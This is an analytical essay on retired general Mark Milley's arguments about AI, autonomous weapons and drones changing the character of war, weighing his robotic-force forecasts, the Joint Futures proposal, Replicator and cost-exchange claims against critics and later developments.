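# Mark Milley on AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War

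## Who Milley is and what he means by a change in the character of war

Mark Milley is a retired American general who argues that artificial intelligence (AI), robots and cheap sensors are changing warfare more deeply than anything since the 1930s, and that the United States is adapting too slowly. He led the US Army as its Chief of Staff from 2015 to 2019. He then became Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer and the president's principal military adviser, and retired on 29 September 2023. Georgetown University's profile page, *Mark Milley*, lists his 1980 degree from Princeton and his position as a distinguished fellow in Georgetown's security studies programme. In February 2024 JPMorgan Chase hired him to advise its board, executives and clients on dangers around the world, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Hires Retired General Mark Milley as Senior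 Adviser* (2024).

Milley made his case in speeches and an essay during his last months in office, and again in 2024 in *Foreign Affairs* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His argument depends on the phrase "a change in the character of war", which has a technical meaning among soldiers. The phrase is still in official use. General Dan Caine, the current Chairman, applied it to AI and autonomous systems in September 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*).

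### Nature and character

The phrase relies on a distinction between the nature and the character of war that goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer whose unfinished book *On War* appeared in 1832, after his death. In Milley's version, the nature of war is what all wars share. Every war is a violent contest of wills for political ends and involves fear, chance and friction, which is Clausewitz's word for the small mishaps that make simple plans hard to carry out. The character of war is where and how people fight and with which weapons, all of which vary. When the rifle replaced the musket, it changed the character of war but not its nature, because governments still used violence to impose their will.

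In *Innovation and National Security*, the text of a May 2023 speech, Milley (2023) said that the character of war changes often but changes fundamentally only once in a while, and that the change now under way is the largest in recorded history.

Milley cites the closing pages of the first chapter of *On War* for this distinction, but it is less neat there than in his use of it. Clausewitz compares war to a chameleon, which in the German changes its *Natur* a little in every case. The standard English translation, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, has "characteristics" instead. The strict division between a fixed nature and a changing character therefore comes partly from later readers. It still helps officers separate the lessons of old wars that last from those that expire, but Milley never states how much change counts as fundamental. He comes closest in his main historical example,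 in which new machines forced armies to change their organisation, their training and the way they prepared leaders. A weapon that fitted into existing units would presumably not count as a fundamental change.

### The interwar analogy

That example is the period between the two world wars, when three technologies matured: motor vehicles on wheels and tracks, military aircraft, and the radio, which let scattered units act together. Britain, France, Germany, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all had access to them. In Milley's account, only Germany initially combined all three into a single way of fighting, the Blitzkrieg, and it overran Europe in 18 months. It eventually lost to the industrial strength of the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies. Milley concludes that the early advantage goes to whoever best organises the use of a technology, even when every rival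 has it. He warns that the United States may not get 18 months to recover next time.

The evidence supports Milley's point about organisation. France in 1940 had more tanks than Germany, but many lacked radios, and commanders had spread a large share of them among the infantry. But Milley makes the source of Germany's advantage sound clearer than it is. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argued in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the German army had no worked-out Blitzkrieg doctrine in 1940 and beat France through a gamble and field commanders who went beyond their orders. Only ten German divisions were armoured. Most of the others walked, and horses pulled their supplies. If Frieser is right, the case supports initiative in the field at least as much as it supports the planned programme for combining technologies that Milley wants.

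Milley's sequence also skips from the 1930s to the present, although he dwells on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the same speech. The atomic bomb arguably did more than the radio to change what a war between great powers could be. A defender could reply that no two armies have fought each other with nuclear weapons, so the conduct of battle changed less than one would think. That is a fair reply, but it also weakens Milley's claim about AI and robots. He ranks that change above every other in history, though no two great powers have fought each other with those weapons either.

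### The battlefield in the 2023 essay

Milley sets out his view most fully in *Strategic Inflection Point*, published in July 2023 in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal. He begins with sensors, arguing that cheap autonomous platforms, commercial satellite pictures and data on people's behaviour will feed AI software that picks out what matters, leaving armed forces few places to hide. In the May speech he counted fitness trackers and phones among the sensors.

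An army can shoot what it can see. Inexpensive drones, guided missiles and loitering munitions (which circle an area until a target appears) shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. Even the fastest platforms will seem slow, and the best-hidden formations will be exposed. Robots and 3D printing will change how forces supply themselves. Attacks through space and computer networks will reach the American homeland, which has nearly always been safe from attack.

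Milley concludes from this that future units must be small, widely dispersed, nearly self-sufficient and always moving, coming together only occasionally to strike. Units this scattered cannot wait for instructions, so he stresses mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and leaves the method to subordinates. He writes that micromanagement from the top "will be ineffective".

The sensors and networks that expose the enemy also show a general where each of his own squads is, which makes micromanagement easier than ever. Because generals would be constantly tempted to micromanage, decentralised command would have to come from training and habit. Milley's emphasis on developing leaders who can work with little guidance suggests that he sees this, though he does not say so explicitly.

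Milley says technology alone does not win wars, and he cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as proof. He says the armed forces must also retire old systems, retrain people and rewrite doctrine, and that they "are not adapting fast enough". The Joint Warfighting Concept is meant to guide these changes. It describes how all the services would fight together on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Its predecessor, AirLand Battle, which the Army developed after studying the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, covered little beyond the Army and the Air Force.

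The essay's survey of earlier concepts gives some reason for caution. *Joint Vision 2010*, a Pentagon paper from 1996, also said that technology would change the character of war, and it promised "full spectrum dominance". Milley now writes that the United States cannot assume dominance in any domain.

### The Joint Futures proposal and what became of it

The military still has to buy the equipment needed to carry out a concept. In 2023 the services' requests for new weapons went through the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of their second-ranking officers that had worked mostly from the bottom up since 1986. Milley wanted what he called a coach with the right authorities, and he proposed a Joint Futures organisation. It would study what war would be like beyond the years covered by the Pentagon's current budget plan, write joint concepts, test them in wargames and experiments,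 and involve allies from the start. Its leader would represent the future force in meetings where everyone else had present needs to defend.

The model was Army Futures Command, which Milley had set up as Army chief and began work in 2018 under a four-star general. He credited it with getting new technology to soldiers faster, in contrast to the Comanche helicopter, the Crusader howitzer and Future Combat Systems, three costly programmes the Army had abandoned.

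DefenseScoop's *Milley’s team readying analysis for establishing new ‘Joint Futures’ organization for DOD* (2023) reported that a small team under Major General Patrick Gaydon had been working on the idea since late 2022. Gaydon told Janes, a defence publisher, that the new body would focus on the future rather than current crises. It might have become a unified command, an agency or an office. In June 2023, Milley said he was "quite confident" his successor would carry it forward, according to DefenseScoop's *Gen. Milley anticipates new ‘Joint Futures’ organization will come to fruition* (2023).

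An opinion piece in The Hill objected that Milley had given "neither evidence nor a persuasive argument" for the premise behind centralising the design of forces. The objection has some merit, because the main evidence in his essay is Army Futures Command, which was then only five years old.

The Pentagon appears never to have set up a command under the Joint Futures name. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy moved partly the other way when they ordered an end to the joint system for setting weapons requirements and returned that work to the services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* quotes critics of the old system who would have agreed with Milley's diagnosis. Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official, described the vice chiefs as trading support for one another's requests, and two other analysts found that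 a request could spend more than 800 days in the system. The reform kept the joint council, which now ranks the military's main operational problems each year, and added a joint board that can direct money towards solving them.

Army Futures Command closed on 2 October 2025, when the Army merged it with its training command into a new Transformation and Training Command, also based mainly in Austin, Texas. John Ferrari, a retired major general, had earlier told reporters that the command's design depended on authority over purchasing that it never received, and that the command was not delivering the expected results. Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025) reports both his criticism and the more hopeful view of General James Rainey, the command's last head, who said that his successor would have more authority and could transform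 the Army faster.

Ferrari's explanation also weighs against the Joint Futures plan. Under the plan in Milley's essay, the new leader would have a say in decisions but no power to buy anything, so a joint body might well have had the same problem.

The closest match to his proposal came three years later from Hegseth, who announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead the command, which is meant to speed the adoption of robotic systems across all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and notes that the department still needs legislation from Congress. Hegseth presented the command as a response to drone warfare and AI-assisted targeting. Its remit is narrower than Milley proposed, covering only autonomous and robotic systems, but it is meant to combine procurement with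 operations, a power that Army Futures Command lacked.

Two weeks later the Army renamed its Futures and Concepts Command, which grew out of the command Milley created, as Futures and Autonomous Systems, according to Sampson (2026) in *LaNeve to industry*. Myers (2026) reported in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* that it will serve as the Army's part of the new joint command.

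### Autonomy, the human loop and the OODA loop

Milley uses "autonomous" both for soldiers who act without orders and for machines that act without a person steering them. Describing the machines requires more careful wording.

A person controls a remotely operated system from a distance. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, flies the aircraft by satellite link from a ground station and fires its missiles. An automated system gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, as an anti-tank mine does when a heavy vehicle passes over it. An autonomous system senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives on a source when it finds one. The line between automated and autonomous systems is blurred, because the Harpy also follows programmed rules. The practical difference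 is that the people who launch a Harpy may not know which radar it will hit, or where.

The "loop" describes what a person does while the system works:

| Arrangement | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve each attack before it happens | A Reaper crew decides on every missile shot |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop the system | A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles under its crew's eyes |
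| Human out of the loop | Can neither approve nor stop an attack once the system is running | A Harpy after launch |

A single weapon can move between these rows. For example, a Patriot crew can switch the battery to a mode that requires their approval before it fires.

The OODA loop comes from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Each side in a fight observes, orients itself, decides and acts, then begins again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed. Milley's example is Napoleon, who he says rose at two in the morning and had his marshals attacking before the British had finished their tea. The example is historically loose, since Napoleon won his famous victories over Austrians, Prussians and Russians. Milley expects AI to give this advantage to the country that first masters its military use. A person who must approve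 each attack adds time to the "decide" step, so the speed he wants is hard to reconcile with the human control he also defends.

### If machines chose the war

By Milley's own definitions, if machines decided when to fight and whom, the character of war would change, and so would part of its nature, which he calls immutable. In the May speech he called war a decision by humans to impose their political will through organised violence. A month later he told NPR, in an interview available as Michigan Public's *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war* (2023), that the nature of war assumes human beings "are driving decision-making".

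Whether AI changes the nature of war or only its character depends largely on which decision the machine makes. If it only picks targets in a war that a government began, the war still involves political purpose, chance and the fear of the people under attack, so even a large change would be one of character. A machine that strikes back under standing orders is harder to classify. People wrote the orders, so the attack still reflects their will in some sense, though nobody may want it at the moment it happens. The definition fails completely only when a machine starts a war for ends that no person set.

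A follower of Clausewitz might argue that war would keep its nature even in that case. *On War* defines war as an act of force to compel the enemy to do our will, and this definition doesn't require "us" to be human, so two powers led by machines could still fight a war in Clausewitz's sense. But this argument makes the claim that war's nature doesn't change true by definition, so we can't use it to predict whether people will stay in charge.

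Milley does not seem to read Clausewitz this way. He told NPR that American policy is to keep humans in the decision-making loop and that adversaries' policy may differ, which implies that governments can choose whether humans decide. He also raised the possibility of international agreements to limit such systems. There would be little need for the policy or the agreements if the nature of war guaranteed that people decide.

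## The forecast that a third of the armed forces will be robotic

In July 2024, less than a year after he retired, Milley guessed at an event run by the news site Axios that "a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic in 10 to 15 years, as Ceder (2024) reported for Army Times. He appears not to have given a newer figure. He had been forecasting robotic forces since at least 2016, much more cautiously at first.

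### How the forecast grew

On 10 March 2016, when he was Army chief, Milley told a conference that in 10 to 15 years robots would be "a very significant component" of ground combat operations. According to Inside Defense, one job he had in mind was resupply, which exposes soldiers to roadside bombs.

Four weeks later, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, he was asked whether unmanned systems would revolutionize the battlefield within ten years. He answered that "revolution might be too strong a word". He didn't expect anything like the change from the horse to the tank or from the musket to the rifle. But he did expect "really widespread use of robotics in ground warfare" in about ten years, and large-scale use of robots in ground combat by "call it 2030". According to Defense One's *Milley*, he was including machines that people steer by hand as well as autonomous ones.

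In January 2018 Milley went further, telling an Army association breakfast that the Army's next vehicles and helicopters would have to work with or without a crew and that "every vehicle is going to have the capability to be robotic". In 10 to 15 years, he said, a commander would be able to choose whether to attack a hill with robots or with soldiers in vehicles (Cox, 2018, *Army Chief Wants Robotic Vehicles, AI for Future Battles*).

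He was more guarded in December 2020, after he had become Chairman. He said tank units without crews and squadrons without pilots were "theoretically conceivable", but added, "I'm not saying it's going to happen". His timeline was also much longer. Garamone (2020) reported in *Milley Makes Case for U.S. Military Keeping Up With Global, Technology Changes* that he thought advanced countries would begin to make significant use of robotics, AI and other new technologies in combination in the mid to late 2030s, the early 2040s or perhaps around midcentury.

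Milley had dropped that caution by March 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Top US general predicts much of world's armies, navies and air forces* reports a podcast interview in which he predicted that much of the world's armed forces would be robotic in 15 years, perhaps sooner. He first gave a fraction a few months later, at the National Press Club in Washington. Garamone's *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence in New Era* quotes him as expecting at least a third of the world's "advanced industrial militaries" to be robotic in 10 to 15 years. He presumably meant a third of each force, though the wording could also mean a third of the countries. In June 2024, a month before the Axios event, he said the world was "on the cusp" of a pilotless air force and a navy without sailors, but added that "it won't be 100 percent", according to MeriTalk.

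| When he spoke | What he expected | Years this points to |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Robots a very significant part of ground combat | 2026 to 2031 |
| April 2016 | Widespread use in ground warfare, then large use in ground combat | About 2026, then 2030 |
| January 2018 | Army vehicles that can fight with or without a crew | 2028 to 2033 |
| December 2020 | Significant use of robotics, AI and other technologies together | Mid-2030s to about 2050 |
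| March 2023 | Much of the world's armed forces robotic | By 2038 |
| Mid-2023 | At least a third of advanced militaries robotic | 2033 to 2038 |
| July 2024 | 25% to a third of the US military robotic | 2034 to 2039 |

Apart from December 2020, Milley's horizon stayed at about 10 to 15 years, so the predicted date moved later each time he spoke. This is common in technology forecasting and usually a bad sign. In his favour, the claim also grew from robots having a significant part in ground combat to robots making up a third of the whole military, a far bigger change that could reasonably be expected later. His confidence didn't rise steadily, as he said "at least" a third in 2023 but "25% to a third" a year later, and Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* gives "up to one-third".

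Milley's comparisons with the shift from musket to rifle are the clearest sign that he changed his mind. In 2016 he told senators that robots would not bring a change that large. In July 2024 he used the same shift as his example of a transformation in warfare and ranked the present one above it. The war in Ukraine is the obvious explanation, since his bolder forecasts all came after Russia's full-scale invasion.

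### The 2016 forecasts, ten years on

Milley was too cautious about the word "revolution". The ten years that the senators asked about ended in April 2026. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and spoke of an "autonomous and robotic revolution" with enormous implications for equipment, doctrine and organisation, as Vincent reported. Politicians use the word often, but there is other evidence for it. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, includes an estimate that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month.

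Milley was right that the use of robotics in ground warfare would become widespread, if a flying drone that hits a tank counts. He may not have meant that. He told the senators that robots were already arriving in the air and at sea, and that land was harder because it is a more complex and dirtier environment. He was right that land would come later, and the machines that did most to change the land war in Ukraine fly.

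The US Army has a poor record with robotic ground vehicles, dating from before Milley took over. The abandoned Future Combat Systems programme was to have linked 14 kinds of manned and unmanned systems through one network. Cox writes that the technology it depended on did not exist. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled its manned ground vehicles in the 2010 budget. The Army then tried to replace the Bradley, its main infantry fighting vehicle, with a Ground Combat Vehicle, but the new vehicle was overweight and over budget, and Congress cut most of the money. In 2018 Milley acknowledged that Future Combat Systems had failed but maintained that the Army had to embrace robotics.

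The next attempt to replace the Bradley was called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, a name that expressed Milley's idea. In 2023 the Army renamed it the XM30, and the competing designs had a crew of two. The Robotic Combat Vehicle, an uncrewed vehicle meant to fight alongside tanks, reached the prototype stage before the Army halted the programme in 2025.

An American commander who wants to take a hill in late 2026 still has to send people in vehicles, even if drones fly ahead of them. The March 2016 forecast runs until 2031, and the 2018 forecast until 2033. The Army could meet the 2016 forecast with small aerial drones. The 2018 forecast looks much less likely to come true, because armies keep armoured vehicles for decades and the Army has not yet fielded any type that can fight without a crew.

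### A third of what?

Milley has never said what he is counting, and the forecast's meaning depends on it. A hypothetical air force with 100 crewed aircraft at $80 million each and 50 drones at $0.5 million each would be one-third robotic by number. By cost, it would be about 0.3% robotic, because the drones would account for $25 million of the $8,025 million total.

Counting missions gives different percentages for the same force. Suppose each crewed aircraft flies 200 times a year, for a total of 20,000 flights. If the drones are weapons that fly once and explode, they add 50 flights and the force is about 0.25% robotic. If they are reusable and fly 400 times each, they add another 20,000 flights and the force is half robotic.

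The robotic share of personnel is harder to count, because a robot doesn't fill a post on the payroll. Milley said in July 2024 that the number of human troops "will probably be reduced" as robots come in, so he may have had jobs in mind. But if each of the 50 drones needs two people to operate it, the invented air force has added 100 people without cutting any. The Congressional Research Service asks how many people thousands of drones would need, and how many that would leave for other work. Hegseth's September announcement included new job specialties for autonomous warfare in every military department, which means more people working with robots, at least to begin with.

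American military aircraft are a real example of the gap between number and cost. In January 2012 Jeremiah Gertler of the Congressional Research Service reported in *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* that crewed aircraft had fallen from 95% of the Pentagon's aircraft in 2005 to 69%. By that count, nearly a third of the American military's aircraft were already robotic twelve years before Milley made his forecast. Most of the drones were Ravens, small reconnaissance aircraft that a soldier launches by hand, and 92% of the money for buying aircraft still went to crewed ones.

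Milley surely meant more than small drones like the Raven. Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst "the most fundamental change"* (2024) describes a robotic, AI-driven third "across land, sea and air forces", and his own examples are tanks, ships and aircraft without crews. The fairest reading is probably that unmanned systems would make up a third of the major vehicles, vessels and aircraft and do work that crews do now. This excludes hand-launched drones and one-way weapons, which armies use up like ammunition. It may also exclude aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground, because AI doesn't drive them. Nothing in the American record so far comes close to the forecast on that reading.

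### Replicator

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to field unmanned systems in bulk began on 28 August 2023, a month before Milley retired. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced that an initiative called Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. They were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, and to cost an enemy more to shoot down than they had cost to buy.

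T.S. Allen directed this first part of Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. In August 2025 he said that the unit had delivered "hundreds" by the time he left and had put thousands more on contract. He called this a win and "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025).

The Congressional Research Service wrote that one former official put the number fielded by summer 2025 at only hundreds, and it kept that sentence in its updated *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). If the official was Allen, as seems likely, the number dates from about June, two months before the deadline. But in the weeks around the deadline, several current and former officials also told DefenseScoop (2025) that the number was in the hundreds. The exact figure is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

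Hicks and Sherman (2026) give the organisers' account of Replicator in *Move Fast and Scale*. They write that it was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, but that they can't say whether it met the goal by August. That admission is more telling because they have an obvious interest in a favourable verdict. They also argue that Replicator was meant to show the Pentagon how to buy new technology quickly, as well as to deliver drones. More than 30 companies won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence suppliers. The work continued after the administration that began it left office, under a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command. In December 2025 the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific called it "very much alive".

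Even if Replicator had fully succeeded, it would have brought the armed forces little closer to the robotic share that Milley forecast. At the rate estimated for Ukraine, 5,000 drones would last about two weeks. Several of the systems the Pentagon has named, such as the Switchblade 600, are single-use loitering munitions. The second part of Replicator, for which the Pentagon bought the first equipment in January 2026, is for shooting down drones, so it doesn't increase the robotic share.

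The cost was also a tiny share of the defence budget. Hicks and Sherman put it at about $1 billion over two years. They also repeat an early estimate of "about 0.5 percent" of the budget, but $500 million a year out of roughly $850 billion is nearer 0.06%.

### Drone purchases and budgets since 2025

Funding has grown a lot since then. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law with $16 billion for new defence technology. At least $7.7 billion of that went to cheap, precise weapons of the kind Replicator was buying, according to an analysis that Hicks and Sherman cite. In November 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army would try to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Drones of this class have also reached operational units. A photo caption on the web page of Hicks and Sherman's history describes a squadron of one-way attack drones that US Central Command had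 recently sent to the Middle East.

The Army has about 450,000 active soldiers, so a million drones would give it more than two per soldier. If Driscoll gets them, Milley's forecast will come true for the Army by simple count well before 2034, but that count will be a poor measure of how the Army fights.

Measured by spending, the forecast is far from coming true. Of the roughly $962 billion the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2026, $13.4 billion, or 1.4%, was for autonomy. Only about $210 million of that was for ground vehicles, which fits the Army's history with them. One year's budget doesn't show the makeup of the whole force, most of which the Pentagon bought long ago, but that older equipment makes a robotic share of one third harder to reach. The ships and aircraft that the services are buying now will still be in use in 2039.

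Hegseth's new command is the strongest sign that this may change. The Pentagon rarely creates commands and last did so in 2019, with Space Command, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Reuters describes a growing realisation inside the Pentagon that it can't keep relying on some of the world's most expensive weapons. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, Myers and Tucker reported in October in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

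General Dan Caine, who now holds Milley's old post, agrees about the direction but gives no number. In April 2026 he said autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). He also said the joint force was still "doing a lot of thinking" about how to apply the technology to drones and to command and control, which sounds like an early stage of planning. Stassis reported his September warning that autonomous systems will hunt military formations. Those systems would belong to the enemy, so the warning could come true without any change in the robotic share of American forces.

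## The argument that the United States is not ready

In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2024, Milley and Eric Schmidt use these expectations to argue that the US armed forces need a systemic overhaul. They expect autonomous weapons and algorithms to dominate future wars and cheap drones to overwhelm costly forces. They believe that America's rivals are ahead in many ways, and that the Pentagon buys too slowly and commands too much from the top. Some of these claims could be true without the others. Drones could transform infantry combat in Ukraine, for instance, and still matter little to the US Navy in the Pacific.

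### Autonomous weapons and the evidence from Ukraine

Milley and Schmidt write that future wars will no longer depend on who has the most people or the best jets, ships and tanks. Their main evidence is Ukraine, where drones use AI to avoid obstacles and pick out possible targets. They expect ground robots to lead the first phase of any future war.

Austin Bay, an American columnist, replied within days in *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future* (2024). He called the forecast "a supposition", which is fair. He also said the theme was old, since the United States was using Predator drones to hunt terrorists more than two decades ago. That is less convincing, because a Predator cost millions of dollars and the essay is about weapons that almost anyone can afford.

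Nearly two years later, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security in Washington wrote in *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that most drones still had a remote pilot or used only simple automation. He agrees with much of the essay, and says jamming is pushing drones towards autonomy because it can break the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Many Ukrainian drones therefore carry software that steers them through the last several hundred metres without a pilot. Others fly up to 600 miles without GPS by matching camera images against stored satellite pictures. Better jamming should lead to more autonomy if software takes over what jamming stops pilots from doing. But it may not always, because some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable that keeps the pilot in control despite jamming.

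Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, had already argued in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that the new weapons had produced mostly familiar results. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. But Germany lost 113% of its starting stock in 1943 alone, as factories kept replacing lost tanks, and few people called the tank obsolete then. Biddle also estimated that Ukraine's artillery, helped by drones that found its targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as a steady trend rather than a sudden break, and explained that armies adapt to new weapons by spreading out, hiding, digging in and jamming.

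Biddle's assumption that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties is out of date. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* has since attributed 80% of casualties to drones. Counting casualties per shell doesn't show whether drones are replacing shells. It is now difficult or impossible for vehicles to move within 15 kilometres of the front, according to *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Biddle's point about adaptation has held up better, since both armies now use nets, jammers and shotguns against drones, and neither has broken through.

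A newer version of the case for continuity holds that drones matter so much in Ukraine because of weaknesses in the armies fighting there. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, abandon their earlier view that drones were bringing a revolution. They argue that drones thrive in Ukraine because Russia could not combine infantry, armour and aircraft well enough to keep moving, and that a fast-moving army with control of the air would drive drone operators from their launch sites. Bay similarly argued in 2024 that the United States can suppress enemy air defences, which neither Russia nor Ukraine can do.

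However, drones themselves may be what stops armies from moving, in which case a better army might get stuck too. No war has settled this, because two large mobile forces with plenty of drones have not yet met in the open. On the other side, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in warfare. Michael O'Hanlon, another American defence analyst, makes a narrower claim that the evidence supports better. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses his view that the war has "revolutionized the close fight". That view leaves open how much the rest of a military must change.

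### What the cost ratios leave out

Milley and Schmidt write that a simple first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed, can cost $500, and that ten of them can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. The ten drones cost $5,000, so the cost-exchange ratio is 2,000 to 1. If it took 100 drones, the ratio would still be 200 to 1.

Even the calculation that assumes 100 drones per tank may overstate the attacker's advantage. It counts immobilised tanks as destroyed and values a Russian tank at $10 million, although published estimates for even the modern T-90M are usually under $5 million. It also leaves out the cost of pilots, technicians, vehicles, radios and training. If these add $450,000 for every tank hit, the attack costs $500,000, and the ratio against a $5 million tank falls to 10 to 1. That is far below 2,000 to 1 but still strongly favours the attacker.

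Armies may still have reason to buy tanks even though much cheaper weapons can destroy them. A Javelin anti-tank missile costs about $200,000 and has threatened tanks worth many times as much since the 1990s. Armies kept their tanks because soldiers still needed protected firepower and nothing cheaper supplied it. Critics of the tank would need to show that it can no longer do this job, which they can't do from its price alone.

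The essay's other main figure is for Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Milley and Schmidt estimate that the attack cost at most $100 million and that American and Israeli interception cost more than $2 billion, a ratio of at least 20 to 1 in Iran's favour. They give no source or breakdown. Iran also fired more than 100 ballistic missiles that night, so the ratio is weak evidence about cheap drones in particular.

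A larger problem is that the ratio leaves out the value of what the interceptors protected. Suppose a $35,000 drone has a one in ten chance of destroying a $300 million aircraft. The expected loss is $30 million, so a $4 million interceptor is good value even though it costs over 100 times as much as the drone. A defender should compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. The drone's price matters mainly because it determines how many more drones will follow.

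The United States spends roughly 100 times as much on defence as Iran, so for quite some time it could afford to spend $20 for every $1 that Iran spends. But it can only fire as many interceptors as its factories have made.

### China and the Pacific

The essay's evidence that rivals are ahead is mixed. Milley and Schmidt point to Russia's experience in Ukraine and to DJI, a Chinese company that makes an estimated 70% of the world's commercial drones. But they also write that no state is fully prepared and that the United States still has the best AI. They write that China's authoritarian system makes its armed forces quick to adopt new ideas, which is odd because they also want American commanders to give up control. China last fought a major war in 1979, so nobody knows how well its forces would use those ideas.

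Some leading drone producers are also on America's side. According to Scharre, Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. He is more pessimistic than the essay about AI, because he thinks Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, which is less time than an army needs to put a new model to use. If he is right, the military that adopts the technology faster will have the advantage, which is close to what Milley and Schmidt call "innovation power".

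The most serious objection to the essay's programme is that a war with China would take place mostly in the air and at sea. *America's Drone Delusion* (Bronk, 2025) makes this argument, while accepting that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat and that the US Army is behind. The longest-ranged first-person-view drones in common use in Ukraine reach about 15 miles, while American fighters, with combat radii of 350 to 600 miles, already need tankers to reach the likely battlefields. Small drones also can't stop ballistic missiles or high-flying jets.

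Unmanned aircraft that could fight at these distances are expensive. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects the more capable ones designed to accompany fighters to cost $20 million to $30 million each. They would also need mechanics, armourers and guards, whom the services would have to take from other work. Drones from some Western start-ups failed in Ukraine under jamming and harsh conditions. China has the world's largest drone industry but is putting most of its effort into crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. It should have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030.

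Milley and Schmidt anticipated part of this, writing that Taiwan would need drones with longer flight times, underwater drones and autonomous sea mines. Bronk agrees that Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands of small drones against a landing, so the two sides disagree more about what the US Air Force and Navy should buy than about Taiwan.

Bronk may overstate the cost of range when he estimates that one-way drones for the Pacific would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Boot writes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that Iran's most common Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000 and can fly up to 1,500 miles. A Shahed is slow and best suited to fixed targets such as runways and fuel tanks, so it would be a poor weapon against a moving fleet. Bronk is right about ships and fighters, but a cheap drone could still threaten the bases they depend on.

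### Faster buying and smaller units

Milley and Schmidt want the Pentagon to replace ten-year procurement cycles with shorter contracts wherever possible and to buy from many more companies. They write that five large firms received over 30% of the Defense Department's contract money in 2022, and that less than 1% of its contracts in 2023 went to venture-backed companies.

When the two discussed the essay that August in NPR's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future*, Schmidt said American procurement suits weapons that take 15 years, while innovation in Ukraine happens every three to six weeks. He wanted the Pentagon to work like a software company, which releases a basic product and improves it every week, and said contractors don't do this because it is illegal. He also suggested the military spend 5% or 10% of its budget on completely new things. Milley liked the idea but thought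 it "a very difficult sell". He agreed procurement systems must be "completely overhauled".

The comparison mixes two kinds of product. Ukrainians can change a drone's radio or software in six weeks, but no country can design a submarine in that time. Schmidt also exaggerated the legal obstacle. Congress has long allowed "other transaction" agreements outside the normal purchasing rules, and the Defense Innovation Unit uses them. American procurement can be fast when leaders insist. Scharre notes that the military fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half after Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007 because of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

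The essay repeats Milley's 2023 call for small, mobile units that can act without headquarters, and it suggests special forces as a template. But special forces have a maxim that they can't be mass-produced, and much of their skill comes from selection and years of training that a whole army couldn't copy. Salinas and LeVay add that drones kill soldiers and vehicles but can't yet destroy a brigade, which takes infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft working together. Bay complains that the essay dwells on weapons and neglects the whole system, including leadership in the White House. That is somewhat unfair, because the essay does ask for new training and leaders. But it gives only a paragraph to how the new units would work, and it doesn't explain how scattered units would combine for a large attack.

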